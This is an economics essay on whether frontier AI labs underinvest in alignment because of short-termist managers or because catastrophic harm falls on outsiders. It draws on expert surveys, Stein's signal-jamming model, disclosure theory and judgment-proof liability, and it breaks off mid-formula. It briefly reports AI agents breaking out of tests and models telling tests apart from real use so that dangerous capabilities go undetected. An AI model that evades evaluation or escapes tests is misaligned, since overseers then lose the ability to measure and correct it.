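# Short-termism or externality as the cause of underinvestment in AI alignment

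## The shortfall and its two explanations

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. The companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs, and each must decide how much to put into alignment. Alignment spending is the money, computing power and staff time that a lab devotes to alignment and to preventing serious harm from its models, plus any delay this work causes. Delay counts because a finished model earns nothing while it is held back for further tests.

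Many people think that frontier labs spend too little on alignment, but they disagree about why. One explanation is myopia, in which a firm gives up investments that would raise its long-run value to make its current results look better. The other is an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who have no part in making it.

A café can have both problems. Suppose the manager earns a bonus on this quarter's profit and skips the yearly service of the coffee machine. Profit rises, but in the spring the machine breaks down, and the repair costs several times as much as the service would have. This is myopia, because the owner would have paid for the service if she had known. Now suppose the café also plays music until two in the morning and keeps the neighbours awake. The owner knows about the music but has no financial reason to pay for soundproofing, because the neighbours'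 lost sleep, which is the externality, doesn't appear in her accounts. A more patient manager would service the coffee machine but still do nothing for the neighbours.

Managers at a lab might similarly shift computing power from the team that looks for hidden faults in the next model to serving more customers. If the faults later drive customers away, the shareholders lose money and would have objected to the shift had they known about it. If the faults instead help a stranger build a weapon, most of the loss falls on people who own no shares, and well-informed shareholders might have approved the shift.

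### Three levels of spending and two gaps

The disagreement is easier to state using three amounts of alignment spending. Actual spending is what a lab's managers choose under the pressures they face. The shareholder optimum is the amount that would maximise the long-run value of the lab's shares if investors could see everything. A lab reaches it when one more dollar of alignment spending would add exactly one dollar to that value. The social optimum is the amount that would be best once harm to everyone counts. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this the efficient level of care, the standard term in law and economics for the point at which the cost of a further precaution equals its benefit to society.

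The myopia gap is the distance from actual spending up to the shareholder optimum. The externality gap is the distance from the shareholder optimum up to the social optimum. Together they make up the whole shortfall:

social optimum − actual spending = myopia gap + externality gap

The externality gap remains even when shareholders have full information. Suppose the next dollar a lab spends on alignment would prevent four dollars of expected harm, only fifty cents of which would have fallen on the lab. Society as a whole would gain three dollars, but shareholders would lose fifty cents, so fully informed shareholders would decline to spend it.

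Both gaps can exist at once, and the dispute is about which is larger. Suppose two labs each spend $100 million a year on alignment when the social optimum is $600 million. At the first lab, the shareholder optimum is $150 million, so myopia accounts for $50 million of the shortfall and the externality for $450 million. At the second, the shareholder optimum is $550 million, so myopia accounts for $450 million and the externality for $50 million, but an outside observer could not tell the two labs apart.

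An outsider with enough access could look up a lab's actual spending, but would have to estimate the two optima, which depend on how likely a disaster is and on what would happen under choices the lab did not make. The myopia gap could even be negative if managers, to impress the market, spent more on visible safety work than it was worth to shareholders.

### How well supported is the premise?

Proving directly that AI alignment receives too little investment would require estimating the socially optimal amount, and any such estimate is subject to all the uncertainty about the risk from AI. Most of the support for the claim is therefore expert opinion, along with some theory about incentives.

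The research project AI Impacts has the longest series of expert opinion, having surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In that survey, 72% of respondents supported more or much more AI safety research, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who published in 2023 at six leading venues. It received replies from 2,052 people, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake.

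The result is close to that of the previous wave, in 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others surveyed 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts reported that 70% thought research on minimising the risks of AI systems should be prioritised more. A third of participants chose "much more", over twice the proportion in 2016. Between the two waves, the researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%, but their support for safety research barely changed.

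Nine in ten people ignored the survey, so those who answered may not be representative. Commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 wave, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a case where people worried about AI risk were three times as likely to answer as everyone else. A reported share of 40% would then correspond to a true share of about 20%, and 72% would fall to about 46%. Christiano chose the factor of three for illustration, and nobody knows the real one, but the example gives a sense of how much bias would eliminate the majority. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a sharper criticism, that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the series, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method, perhaps in part because her team described it too briefly in 2022.

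A more important weakness here is that someone can want a kind of research to rank higher in the world's priorities without judging that a particular company's budget for it is too small. Frontier-lab staff are best placed to judge those budgets, but the organisers think they are probably underrepresented in the sample, because their companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names.

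Support is also weaker for delay, which is a large part of what a lab can give up for alignment. Portfolio reports that when respondents in the 2024 wave were asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. A more recent poll had a similar result, though it is much weaker evidence. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. There is thus decent evidence that researchers want more safety research, but only mixed evidence that they want labs to wait longer.

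Better evidence would come from asking experts whether worthwhile precautions are going unused, and one study comes close to doing that. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of risk, first on current trajectories and then with reasonable, cost-effective measures in place. On current trajectories, the specialists gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, meaning over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or something comparable. With the measures in place, the number fell to five, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). If those judgments are right, there is a shortfall, because cost-effective precautions are not being taken. However, the participants specialise in AI risk, so one would expect them to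 take it seriously. The risks also range from cyberattacks to false information, so some of the missing precautions are up to governments rather than labs, although the specialists placed the highest responsibility on developers and governance bodies alike.

The theoretical case starts from the fact that labs mostly set their own level of care. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risk as its models become more capable. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law, but most risk management remains voluntary. Labs can still take plenty of care under a voluntary system, but any flaw in a lab's incentives directly affects how much care it takes.

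Trout argues that such flaws exist and lead frontier AI developers to undersupply safety research. This research has high upfront fixed costs, and much of the benefit goes to rivals who paid nothing for it. Firms also race for market share, and some may lack the assets to pay for the damage they could cause. Trout includes managers' incentives and short-term profits in his general list of market distortions, but none of the six headings in his analysis of frontier AI covers them. His diagnosis therefore leans towards the externality, though he also points to some overconfidence among founders. He works for a company that insures AI risks and has an interest in the conclusion that the market needs insurance, though he states that the company did not fund the research.

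In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults in September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). This is closer to the premise than anything in the researcher surveys, but the respondents have little way of knowing what labs spend, and the poll followed a summer of bad news about AI agents breaking out of tests.

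### The case against the premise

Some people think that current spending is about right. The simplest reason to think so is a low estimate of the danger. The socially optimal level of spending depends on the probability of serious harm multiplied by its size. The median surveyed researcher puts that probability at one in ten, so someone who puts it at one in ten thousand will arrive at a far smaller optimum and may find that labs already meet it. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes many premises behind the gravest warnings as hotly contested. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. That result is compatible with the 10% median, since someone can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry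 more about something else day to day. But it suggests that many of those who want "more safety research" have misinformation or misuse in mind, and less often a system that escapes control.

Another objection is that, although the danger is real, alignment research is short of good ideas and people who can have them, rather than money. On this view, a lab that doubled its alignment budget would bid up the salaries of the same few hundred specialists, hiring many of them from other labs' alignment teams, and the world would be no safer. The return on an extra dollar would then fall quickly, so the social optimum would be not far above actual spending.

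This objection is strong against a sudden increase in research budgets but weaker against one spread over several years, because higher salaries draw new people into the field and labs can retrain researchers they already employ. It also applies poorly to some kinds of alignment spending. Running known tests on a model for another month takes computing power and patience, but few new ideas. Similarly, a lab doesn't need new theory to move ten engineers from a product to monitoring its own AI agents, only a decision about how to use their time.

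On balance, the premise that labs spend too little on alignment is plausible and moderately well supported, but the size of the shortfall is very uncertain. Readers who reject the premise can still consider whether myopia or externalities would be to blame if there were a shortfall.

### Not seeing the spending and not believing the risk

Both explanations involve what investors know, and it is easy to run together two quite different things that they might not know.

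Investors may be unable to see what a lab spends on alignment. Computing power used for safety tests looks the same on an electricity bill as computing power used for a new product, and a large safety team may do good work or very little. Even outsiders with special access struggle to publish what they find. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring the pace of its development. When METR published the results in November 2026, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones. The researchers were not studying the alignment budget, but an ordinary investor trying to check that budget would have far less access than they did. When investors cannot see a cut, managers face no immediate penalty for making it, which encourages short-termism.

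Investors may also see the whole budget and regard it as waste because they do not believe the risk is real. Publishing the accounts would not change their minds and might even lead them to press for cuts. Only evidence about the danger could persuade them, and this is hard to produce. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Even an investor with access to all of a lab's files might therefore reasonably doubt the risk.

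Investors who doubt the risk from AI can appear short-termist, because in both cases the share price does not reflect the value of work that protects the company's future. The people who run the labs are harder to describe as disbelievers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures do not show what their investors think, and even an investor who fully agrees with the statement may decline to pay for the work if nearly all the people it would protect have no connection to the company.

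### Why the diagnosis matters

The two imaginary labs are each $500 million short of the social optimum. Both could adopt a horizon-lengthening reform, a change in ownership, pay or control that makes managers care more about later results. For instance, executives might receive shares that they cannot sell for ten years. If the reform works perfectly, each lab's spending rises to its shareholder optimum. This reduces the second lab's shortfall to $50 million, but the first lab spends only $50 million more and remains $450 million short. Its managers are now patient and serve their shareholders faithfully, so they have no further reason to spend.

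A law that made labs pay for harm to outsiders would narrow the other gap by raising the shareholder optimum towards the social one. But managers who attend only to this year's share price may not respond much to a lawsuit that might be filed in ten years. At a very short-termist lab, the law could therefore raise the shareholder optimum while leaving actual spending about the same.

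## How managers come to cut spending that investors would value

Cancelling a project that shareholders would have wanted does not obviously benefit a manager. A share's price reflects what investors expect the company to earn in all future years. If investors can tell that managers cut useful spending to raise this year's profit, they should value the shares less, so managers who care about the share price should keep the spending. The financial economist Michael Jensen argued along these lines in 1986. He thought that short-termism came from managers who held little stock and earned bonuses on accounting profit, or who misunderstood what determines share prices.

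In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) built a mathematical model in which managers cut worthwhile spending even though investors are rational and aren't fooled. The more managers care about the share price, the more they cut. Stein wrote about companies in general, but his model gives a precise account of how investor pressure could hold a lab's alignment spending below the level that would be best for shareholders.

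### Hidden borrowing from next year

Stein starts from a company's natural earnings, meaning what it would earn in a year if its managers never sacrificed later profit for current profit. Natural earnings have two parts. The permanent part, z, changes by a small amount, u, each year, and each change lasts. The transitory part, v, is luck that disappears by the following year. For a café, a new office block across the road raises the permanent part, while a hot July raises the transitory part. Neither managers nor investors can observe the two parts separately.

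natural earnings in year t = zₜ + vₜ, where zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Managers can make this year look better by borrowing from next year's earnings. They do this without a bank, by skipping some spending that would have paid off next year. This adds an amount b to this year's earnings and takes a larger amount, c(b), from next year's. A lab might cancel $10 million of tests on a new model and lose $12 million the year after on repairs and departing customers. Reported earnings are therefore

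eₜ = natural earnings + bₜ − c(bₜ₋₁)

The cost of the last dollar borrowed is c′(b), the slope of the cost curve. Stein assumes that the first dollar costs 1 + r, where r is the yearly return that shareholders require. If r is 10%, that dollar costs $1.10 next year. Further dollars cost more, because managers give up their least profitable projects first and then better ones.

Stein also assumes that outsiders cannot see b. This would be wrong for a new factory, but it is reasonable for a company that assigns extra staff to client service. That work builds loyalty that raises later earnings, while the accounts show only higher running costs. Much alignment spending is just as hard for outsiders to identify.

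Investors use reported earnings to forecast the future. They know that managers borrow, so they correct the reported figure for the borrowing they expect and arrive at an estimate of natural earnings. Their forecast is a weighted average of these estimates for the current year and all earlier ones. The weight on the current year is α₀:

α₀ = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2

Here k is the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the luck. When luck dominates, investors learn little from one good year, and both k and α₀ are close to zero. When most changes last, α₀ is close to one. A k of 0.05 gives an α₀ of 0.2, and a k of 0.5 gives an α₀ of 0.5.

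An extra dollar of earnings today raises the forecast for every future year by α₀ dollars. The company's market value is the sum of those forecasts, each discounted at the rate r, so it rises by

α₀/(1+r) + α₀/(1+r)² + α₀/(1+r)³ + … = α₀/r

With r at 10% and α₀ at 0.2, a dollar of extra earnings adds two dollars to the company's market value.

### The manager's choice

The manager in the model owns shares, sells a fraction π of them at today's price and keeps the rest. This fraction measures capital market pressure, the weight managers put on today's share price. Selling shares is only one way to interpret it. It can also stand for the chance that a hostile buyer takes over the company, for the company's need to issue new shares, or for pay that depends on the share price. The company pays out all its earnings as dividends, so the manager wants to make this sum as large as possible:

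eₜ + πPₜ + (1 − π)eₜ₊₁/(1 + r)

The first term is this year's earnings. The second is the money from selling shares at the price P, and the third is next year's earnings on the shares the manager keeps, discounted by one year. Later years don't appear because this year's borrowing affects earnings only this year and next. Stein acknowledges a small inconsistency, since the manager plans to keep the remaining shares for ever but sells some of them a year later. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 6*, a Stanford course, suggests imagining a new manager every year.

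Suppose the manager borrows one more dollar. This year's earnings rise by a dollar and the share price by α₀/r, of which the manager receives the fraction π. Next year's earnings fall by c′(b), but the manager bears that loss only on the shares she has kept. She goes on borrowing until the gain from another dollar equals the loss:

1 + πα₀/r = (1 − π)c′(b)/(1 + r)

Rearranging gives Stein's result:

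c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] · [1 + πα₀/r]

The left-hand side is what the last project the manager cut would have returned next year per dollar spent. Subtracting one gives the hurdle rate, the lowest return at which she will still fund a project. If π is zero, the hurdle rate is r, which is what shareholders want. A higher π raises the hurdle rate by increasing both brackets. The first grows because she leaves more of next year's loss to whoever buys her shares, and the second grows because she gains more from a higher price today.

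If a company has r at 10%, π at 0.05 and α₀ at 0.2, a dollar of borrowing is worth $1.10 to the manager, with a dollar coming from earnings and ten cents from the share price. Each dollar the company loses next year costs her 0.95/1.10, or about 86 cents. She borrows until the last dollar borrowed costs the company $1.10/0.864, or about $1.27, next year. She also turns down any project that returns less than about 27%, although shareholders would accept 10%.

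The distortion grows quickly. If π is 0.2 and α₀ is 0.5, a dollar of extra earnings raises the company's value by five dollars. The manager gains two dollars for each dollar she borrows, and each dollar of next year's loss costs her only 73 cents. Her hurdle rate is 175%, so she would cancel a $1 million testing programme that would save the company $2.5 million the following year.

These values of π and α₀ are illustrations. A manager with a 27% hurdle rate cuts projects that return between 10% and 27%, so the amount of spending lost depends on how many of those projects the lab has. In Smith's version with a simple cost curve, managers borrow half as much when the cost of borrowing rises twice as fast.

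### Why the cuts persist when investors expect them

Suppose a company has natural earnings of $100 million a year, but its managers secretly cut $10 million of useful spending every year, and each cut lowers the next year's earnings by $12 million. From the second year on, the company reports $98 million. Investors expect the cuts, so they add back the missing $2 million and value the company correctly. The cuts raise earnings by $10 million in the first year and lower them by $2 million in every later year. At a 10% discount rate, the later losses have a present value of $20 million, so shareholders are $10 million worse off.

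A manager who has been making these cuts would lose money by stopping. If she makes no cut this year, the company still bears the cost of last year's cut and reports earnings of $88 million. Investors cannot see that she has stopped, so they assume that the figure includes the usual $10 million borrowed from next year's earnings and estimate natural earnings at only $90 million. With α₀ at 0.2, they lower their forecast by $2 million a year, and the company's value falls by $20 million. If the manager owns 1% of the shares and sells a twentieth of her holding, she gives up $100,000 in dividends and loses $10,000 on the sale. The shares she keeps gain about $104,000 from next year's better earnings, so stopping costs her about $6,000. Announcing that she had made no cut would not help, because a manager who had made the usual cut could make the same announcement.

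Investors cannot solve the problem by trusting managers either. If they believed that no manager cut spending to raise current earnings, one who secretly cut $10 million would appear to run a company with natural earnings of $110 million, so she would be just as tempted to cut. Economists call this signal-jamming. Managers secretly distort a figure that others use to judge them, and they have an incentive to do so even though the others expect the distortion and allow for it. Stein compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

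The model also undermines a common test for myopia. John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found in 1985 that share prices usually rose when companies announced more investment, and Jensen concluded that managers had no reason to hold investment back. But a manager with a 27% hurdle rate announces only projects that she expects to return more than 27%. That is better news for investors than a project that merely beats 10%, so the share price should rise even more. Similarly, a lab's share price could rise when it announces a safety programme even if its managers had quietly cancelled several others that shareholders would have wanted. Accounting data are not much help, since managers have the least reason to cut the spending that accounts show most clearly.

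### The benchmark is what shareholders want

The most important step for alignment is Stein's assumption that the first dollar of borrowing costs exactly 1 + r. Under this assumption, the company's long-run value is highest when managers borrow nothing, so every project they give up would have returned at least r to shareholders. Stein therefore assumes that shareholders would have wanted the lost projects and does not need to argue for it.

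This is reasonable in a theory about shareholders and managers, but it is a substantial assumption about alignment spending. In the model, the return is only the money that reaches the company, so c(b) excludes any harm that a project prevents elsewhere, however large. The following table shows the effect per dollar spent of three imaginary safety projects at a lab whose shareholders require a 10% return.

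| Project | Returned to the lab next year | Harm to outsiders prevented | Patient manager, 10% hurdle | Pressured manager, 27% hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a fault that large customers would notice | $1.50 | none | funds it | funds it |
| Longer reliability tests | $1.20 | none | funds it | cuts it |
| Checks against misuse by strangers | $0.50 | $3.50 | cuts it | cuts it |

Short-termism explains only why a manager would cut the reliability tests. The checks against misuse do the most good by far, but they lose money for shareholders, so even a manager who never intends to sell a share would cut them.

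Visibility would not change this. If investors could see b, they would deduct the present value of next year's loss from the share price as soon as the manager made a cut. The dollar of extra earnings would no longer mislead them, and her calculation would become

1 = πc′(b)/(1 + r) + (1 − π)c′(b)/(1 + r)

The two terms on the right add up to c′(b)/(1 + r), so c′(b) equals 1 + r whatever the value of π. Full visibility therefore eliminates the myopia in Stein's model, even for a manager under heavy pressure. In the table, it would restore the reliability tests, but investors who could see the checks against misuse would welcome their removal.

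People similarly confuse short-termism with externalities when they discuss climate change. Roe (2022), in *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, argues that making the stock market more patient would have little or no effect on climate change. A post on the blog of ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, attributes the damage to companies' ability to push costs onto others, which leads a selfish company to pollute whether its horizon is short or long. In their work on corporate social responsibility, Bénabou and Tirole (2009) also distinguish a firm that takes a longer view from one that does good on behalf of its stakeholders.

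Calling a cut in alignment spending myopic therefore implies that the work would have earned the lab a financial return of at least r by keeping customers, avoiding repairs or preventing lawsuits. This may well be true of much alignment work, but the fact that a manager made the cut in secret or in a hurry does not prove it.

### Start-ups and companies with cash

Stein expected myopia to be stronger at some companies than at others. If a young company's profits will come from a product it has not finished, this year's earnings are a poor guide to its future, and α₀ is small. Jensen had cited start-ups such as the biotechnology firm Genentech, which had high share prices while losing money, as evidence that investors do not punish long-term spending. Stein replied that pressure on current earnings should be weakest at such companies. A money manager told him that analysts of high-tech start-ups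 joked that they did not worry about current earnings until the earnings turned positive. Stein added that the pressure may be much stronger at mature companies.

This applies to a frontier lab to the extent that its value depends on future products, but it protects the lab less than it seems to. Even if α₀ is zero, the hurdle rate in Stein's formula is (1 + r)/(1 − π) − 1, which is about 16% when π is 0.05 and 37.5% when π is 0.2, because the manager still passes part of next year's loss to the people who buy her shares. Start-ups also often need to sell new shares, which raises π. With α₀ at 0.05 and π at 0.5, the hurdle rate is 175%, the same as in the mature company above.

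Investors may judge a loss-making company by its revenue growth or number of users, and managers can raise those figures by moving engineers from safety work to sales and new features. The signal-jamming argument then applies to revenue instead of profit, and α₀ becomes the weight investors put on revenue. Stein did not model this case, but the argument requires only a figure that predicts the company's future and that managers can raise in a way outsiders cannot see.

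Cash is another protection. A company that can pay for its investments from its own reserves does not need to impress buyers of new shares, so π is lower. One that expects to need money soon is under pressure well before it tries to raise it. Rules about control matter for the same reason. Stein cites a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies in which American executives ranked a higher share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. The researchers attributed the difference partly to insider-dominated boards, which protected Japanese managers from hostile takeovers. How well a given lab is protected depends on its cash and on who controls it.

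Jensen thought such protection did more harm than good. In his view, managers with spare cash spend it on projects that suit themselves, and pressure from investors stops them. Stein accepts that pressure has this benefit, but doubts that it removes only the bad projects when investors don't know everything managers know. After leveraged buyouts, in which the buyers load a company with debt, companies tend to cut both running costs and investment. These cuts are consistent with eliminating either waste or useful work.

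Joining a research unit to a mature business, as Google DeepMind is joined to the rest of Alphabet, can both weaken and strengthen managers' incentive to cut the unit's spending. The parent's cash lowers π, but investors can infer a lot about the parent's future from its current earnings, so α₀ is higher and managers may take money from the research unit to improve the group's profit. Stein gives the example of Analog Devices, a chip maker that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance young technology firms. Analog's profits did not include those firms' losses until accounting rules changed in 1985. Over the next three years, the losses averaged 18% of profits. The subsidiary's new investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's own research budget kept growing.

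The timing fits the theory, although this is a single case and Stein calls it only suggestive. But Analog reported the losses on a separate line, where investors could have recognised them as investment. This fits the theory less well, because it should have reduced the temptation to cut.

### Private knowledge and wrong prices

Stein finds three sources of myopia in the theoretical literature: managers can make cuts that investors don't see, managers can know more than investors about the company's prospects, and share prices can be wrong. Either of the last two can produce myopia even when investors see every decision.

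In an example from Stein's *Takeover threats and managerial myopia* (1988), a sound company has a bad year, and shareholders, who know less about it than its managers do, let the share price fall too far. A hostile buyer can then acquire the company cheaply. Managers who fear this may sacrifice long-term projects to keep profits up and show that the company is sound.

*The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, a working paper by Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2022, revised June 2026), argues that such a cut can give investors useful information. In its model, a company's share price falls and only the manager knows whether the trouble is temporary. Investors would not believe her if she said it was, but she can cut research and development to raise reported earnings. A company in lasting trouble has lower earnings to begin with and would be hurt more by losing the investment,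 so reporting the same earnings would cost it more. Strong earnings therefore make investors more confident that the trouble will pass. In Stein's model, by contrast, the cuts are hidden and investors learn nothing from them.

To test this, Aghamolla and colleagues used a 2003 scandal in which American regulators investigated 25 mutual fund groups over illegal trading. Customers withdrew their money, and the funds had to sell shares in companies that had nothing to do with the scandal. The study covered 81,574 quarterly results from 2000 to 2006. In 11.2% of them, the company met or beat analysts' profit forecasts by no more than one cent a share while reducing its research spending. This was 24.9 percentage points more likely at companies in which the tainted funds held relatively large stakes. When these companies met their forecasts in this way, their shares returned 0.9% more around the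 announcement, and for at least two years afterwards they outperformed similar companies that had missed their forecasts.

Companies that miss forecasts may be in worse shape for reasons the matching did not capture, so the long-run comparison is weaker evidence than the selling pressure. Still, executives at the companies that cut research also bought more of their own companies' shares, which suggests they knew the trouble was temporary. Companies that beat their forecasts by more than three cents showed no sign of having cut research to get there, as one would expect if they felt no pressure to impress investors.

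If a lab cut alignment spending after a bad quarter, its managers might likewise be showing confidence. The cut would still widen the myopia gap, because spending would be below what managers would choose if investors already knew the truth, but shareholders would get a more accurate share price. Aghamolla and colleagues also point out that large-scale evidence of big long-term losses from myopia remains limited. The evidence that managers cut investment under pressure is stronger.

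Mispriced shares also cause myopia. Stein cites work on noise traders, people who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to a company's value. Their trades temporarily move the price, so a manager who must sell soon sees long-term investment as riskier than it is and demands a higher return from it. Hellwig (2026), in *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis*, finds that rational shareholders can cause similar distortions even when managers play no part. In his model, one group of shareholders invests and later sells to another, at a price that overreacts to news arriving in between. The first group invests too much at the start because it hopes to sell at an inflated price, but it abandons sound projects when the market becomes too pessimistic.

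If investors wrongly dismiss the risk from AI, they could cause myopia of this kind, because the share price would undervalue work that protects the company. However, Hellwig's result suggests that wrong prices don't always lead to too little spending. If investors exaggerated the commercial value of safety work, a lab might overspend on it for a while.

### When publishing more makes the cuts worse

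Full visibility would cure the myopia caused by hidden cuts, but companies can publish only some of what investors would need. In *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft*, Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2016) distinguish hard information, such as quarterly earnings, which outsiders can verify, from soft information, such as the quality of a company's staff, which they cannot. They argue that publishing more hard information can make managers cut more of the spending whose benefits show up only in soft information.

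In one model, a company is either strong or weak, and only a strong one has a worthwhile investment to make. The investment raises the company's long-run value but makes a poor result this year more likely. Weak companies always have poor results, so investors lower the share price when they see a poor result. The more precisely a company publishes its earnings, the more likely investors are to see a strong company's poor result. A manager who cares about the current share price therefore invests less.

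Suppose a strong company would add $30 million to its long-run value by investing fully, and would be worth $30 million more than a weak company even if it invested nothing. Its manager gives the current share price two-thirds of the weight in her decisions. By the formulas of Edmans and colleagues, she invests fully as long as the chance that investors learn the company's true earnings is no more than 50%. If they are certain to learn them, she makes only 41% of the investment, so the company is worth less even though investors know more about it.

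Secrecy also makes it more expensive to raise money. Investors who know little about a company worry about trading against people who know more, so they demand a larger stake for their money. Edmans and colleagues therefore do not recommend secrecy for every company. A company with very good opportunities, or with a manager who cares little about the current share price, can publish precise earnings and still invest fully. Others may do better to publish less, as some have tried to do. When Google went public, it said it would not give earnings forecasts, and in 2001 Porsche accepted expulsion from a German share index because it refused to report every quarter.

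Such a policy is hard to keep, because a manager who invests and happens to have a good year will want to publish the result anyway. Investors then treat silence as bad news, so eventually every manager publishes. In *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, an earlier version of the work, Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013) suggest that a government could help by capping how much companies disclose. They add that the right level differs between companies while a regulation usually applies to all of them, and that a regulator may care more about protecting small investors than about investment.

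What a lab publishes matters more than how much it publishes. Detailed quarterly profits would make the cost of alignment work more visible, but not its benefits. Publishing the alignment budget as well would help investors notice a cut, but they still would not know whether the money had paid for good research. Edmans and colleagues make this point about research and development in general, where the accounts show the amount spent but the quality of the research may take years to emerge. If investors rewarded safety scores on a standard test, managers would have a reason to spend money on raising those scores instead of fixing faults the test does not measure.

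In their model, publishing the company's long-run value itself fully corrects the underinvestment. The share price then equals that value, and the manager invests fully however much she cares about the price. To do the same, a lab would have to give investors credible evidence of the future losses that its alignment work prevents, including losses from accidents that have never happened.

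## Why fully informed investors might still not pay

If investors had credible evidence of every loss that alignment work prevents, the myopia gap would close, but the lab's share price would still reflect only the losses its owners bear. In a catastrophe, those would be a small part of the total loss.

### Shareholders can lose only what they own

Shareholders have limited liability, which means the most they can lose is the value of their shares. If a company cannot pay what it owes, its victims can take the company's assets but not the shareholders' houses or savings. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if a court could order it to pay more than it has.

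Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects the care people take. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident as though it would cost $30,000. In Shavell's model, precautions cost x and lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm L. Society does best when the injurer minimises

x + p(x)·L

This gives the efficient level of care. An injurer who must pay for any accident, but whose assets y are smaller than L, instead minimises x + p(x)·y and takes less care. His care rises with his assets, and if he owns little enough, he takes none. He may also take on activities he should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets. It builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose only the $100 million.

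Now imagine a lab worth $1.5 trillion whose next model could cause a catastrophe that destroys the lab and does $100 trillion of harm to outsiders. A safety programme would cut the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. The programme is worth $1.5 billion to shareholders (0.1% of $1.5 trillion) and $101.5 billion to society as a whole (0.1% of $101.5 trillion). If it costs $2 billion, fully informed shareholders will turn it down, although society would get back about $50 for every dollar spent.

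The cap on shareholders' losses doesn't matter for smaller accidents. If a model did $20 billion of damage and the courts made the lab pay for all of it, shareholders would lose the full $20 billion and would want the lab to take care accordingly. If it did $10 trillion of damage, they would bear at most 15%, and at $100 trillion only 1.5%, so the incentive is weakest for the worst accidents. A lab that grows more valuable has more to lose, which strengthens the incentive, but the harm its models could do may grow as well.

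All this assumes that victims can win in court. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes injurers who cannot pay from those who never face a court, and notes that both ways of escaping liability create an externality. A lab might never face a court if, for example, nobody could trace an engineered virus to the model that helped design it.

Courts can strengthen the incentive to take care by holding an injurer liable only when he took less than proper care. Taking proper care then removes his liability instead of just making it less likely, and Shavell finds that some injurers will take it even though they could not pay for the whole harm. For a lab, this would require a court that could define proper care in alignment and was still functioning after the accident.

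Judgment-proof injurers can also take too much care. An injurer who would lose everything in an accident buys some of his precautions with money that victims would otherwise collect. According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, this can lead to too much care only if precautions make an accident less likely, not if they only make it smaller. The effect is tiny for the imaginary lab, because its discount on each dollar of precaution is about equal to the probability of the accident, while it ignores more than 98% of the harm.

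### When every investment is worthless

The $1.5 billion figure assumes that shareholders would survive a catastrophe and care about the money they lost. If the catastrophe destroyed the whole economy, the share price might respond even less to the risk, because investors choose between assets by comparing their returns, and every asset would be worthless.

Suppose $100 invested in the lab will be worth $110 in a year, and $100 in a government bond will be worth $105, unless a catastrophe makes both worthless. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected values are $108.90 and $103.95. Removing the danger raises both by about 1%, so the lab's shares become no more attractive relative to the bond. The same is true relative to a rival lab's shares, because the rival's owners benefit just as much.

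By contrast, a 1% chance of an accident that ruined only the lab would lower the expected payment on its shares to $108.90 and leave the bond at $105. Investors would pay less for the shares, and would pay more for them if the lab removed the danger. A lab's share price can therefore fall because of the risk of a ruinous lawsuit while barely responding to the risk that the lab will end the world.

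Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, presents a formal version of this. In each period of the model, AI takes off with probability p, and a take-off kills everyone with probability d. The price of a share relative to its dividend depends on

(1 − p) + p(1 − d)·G

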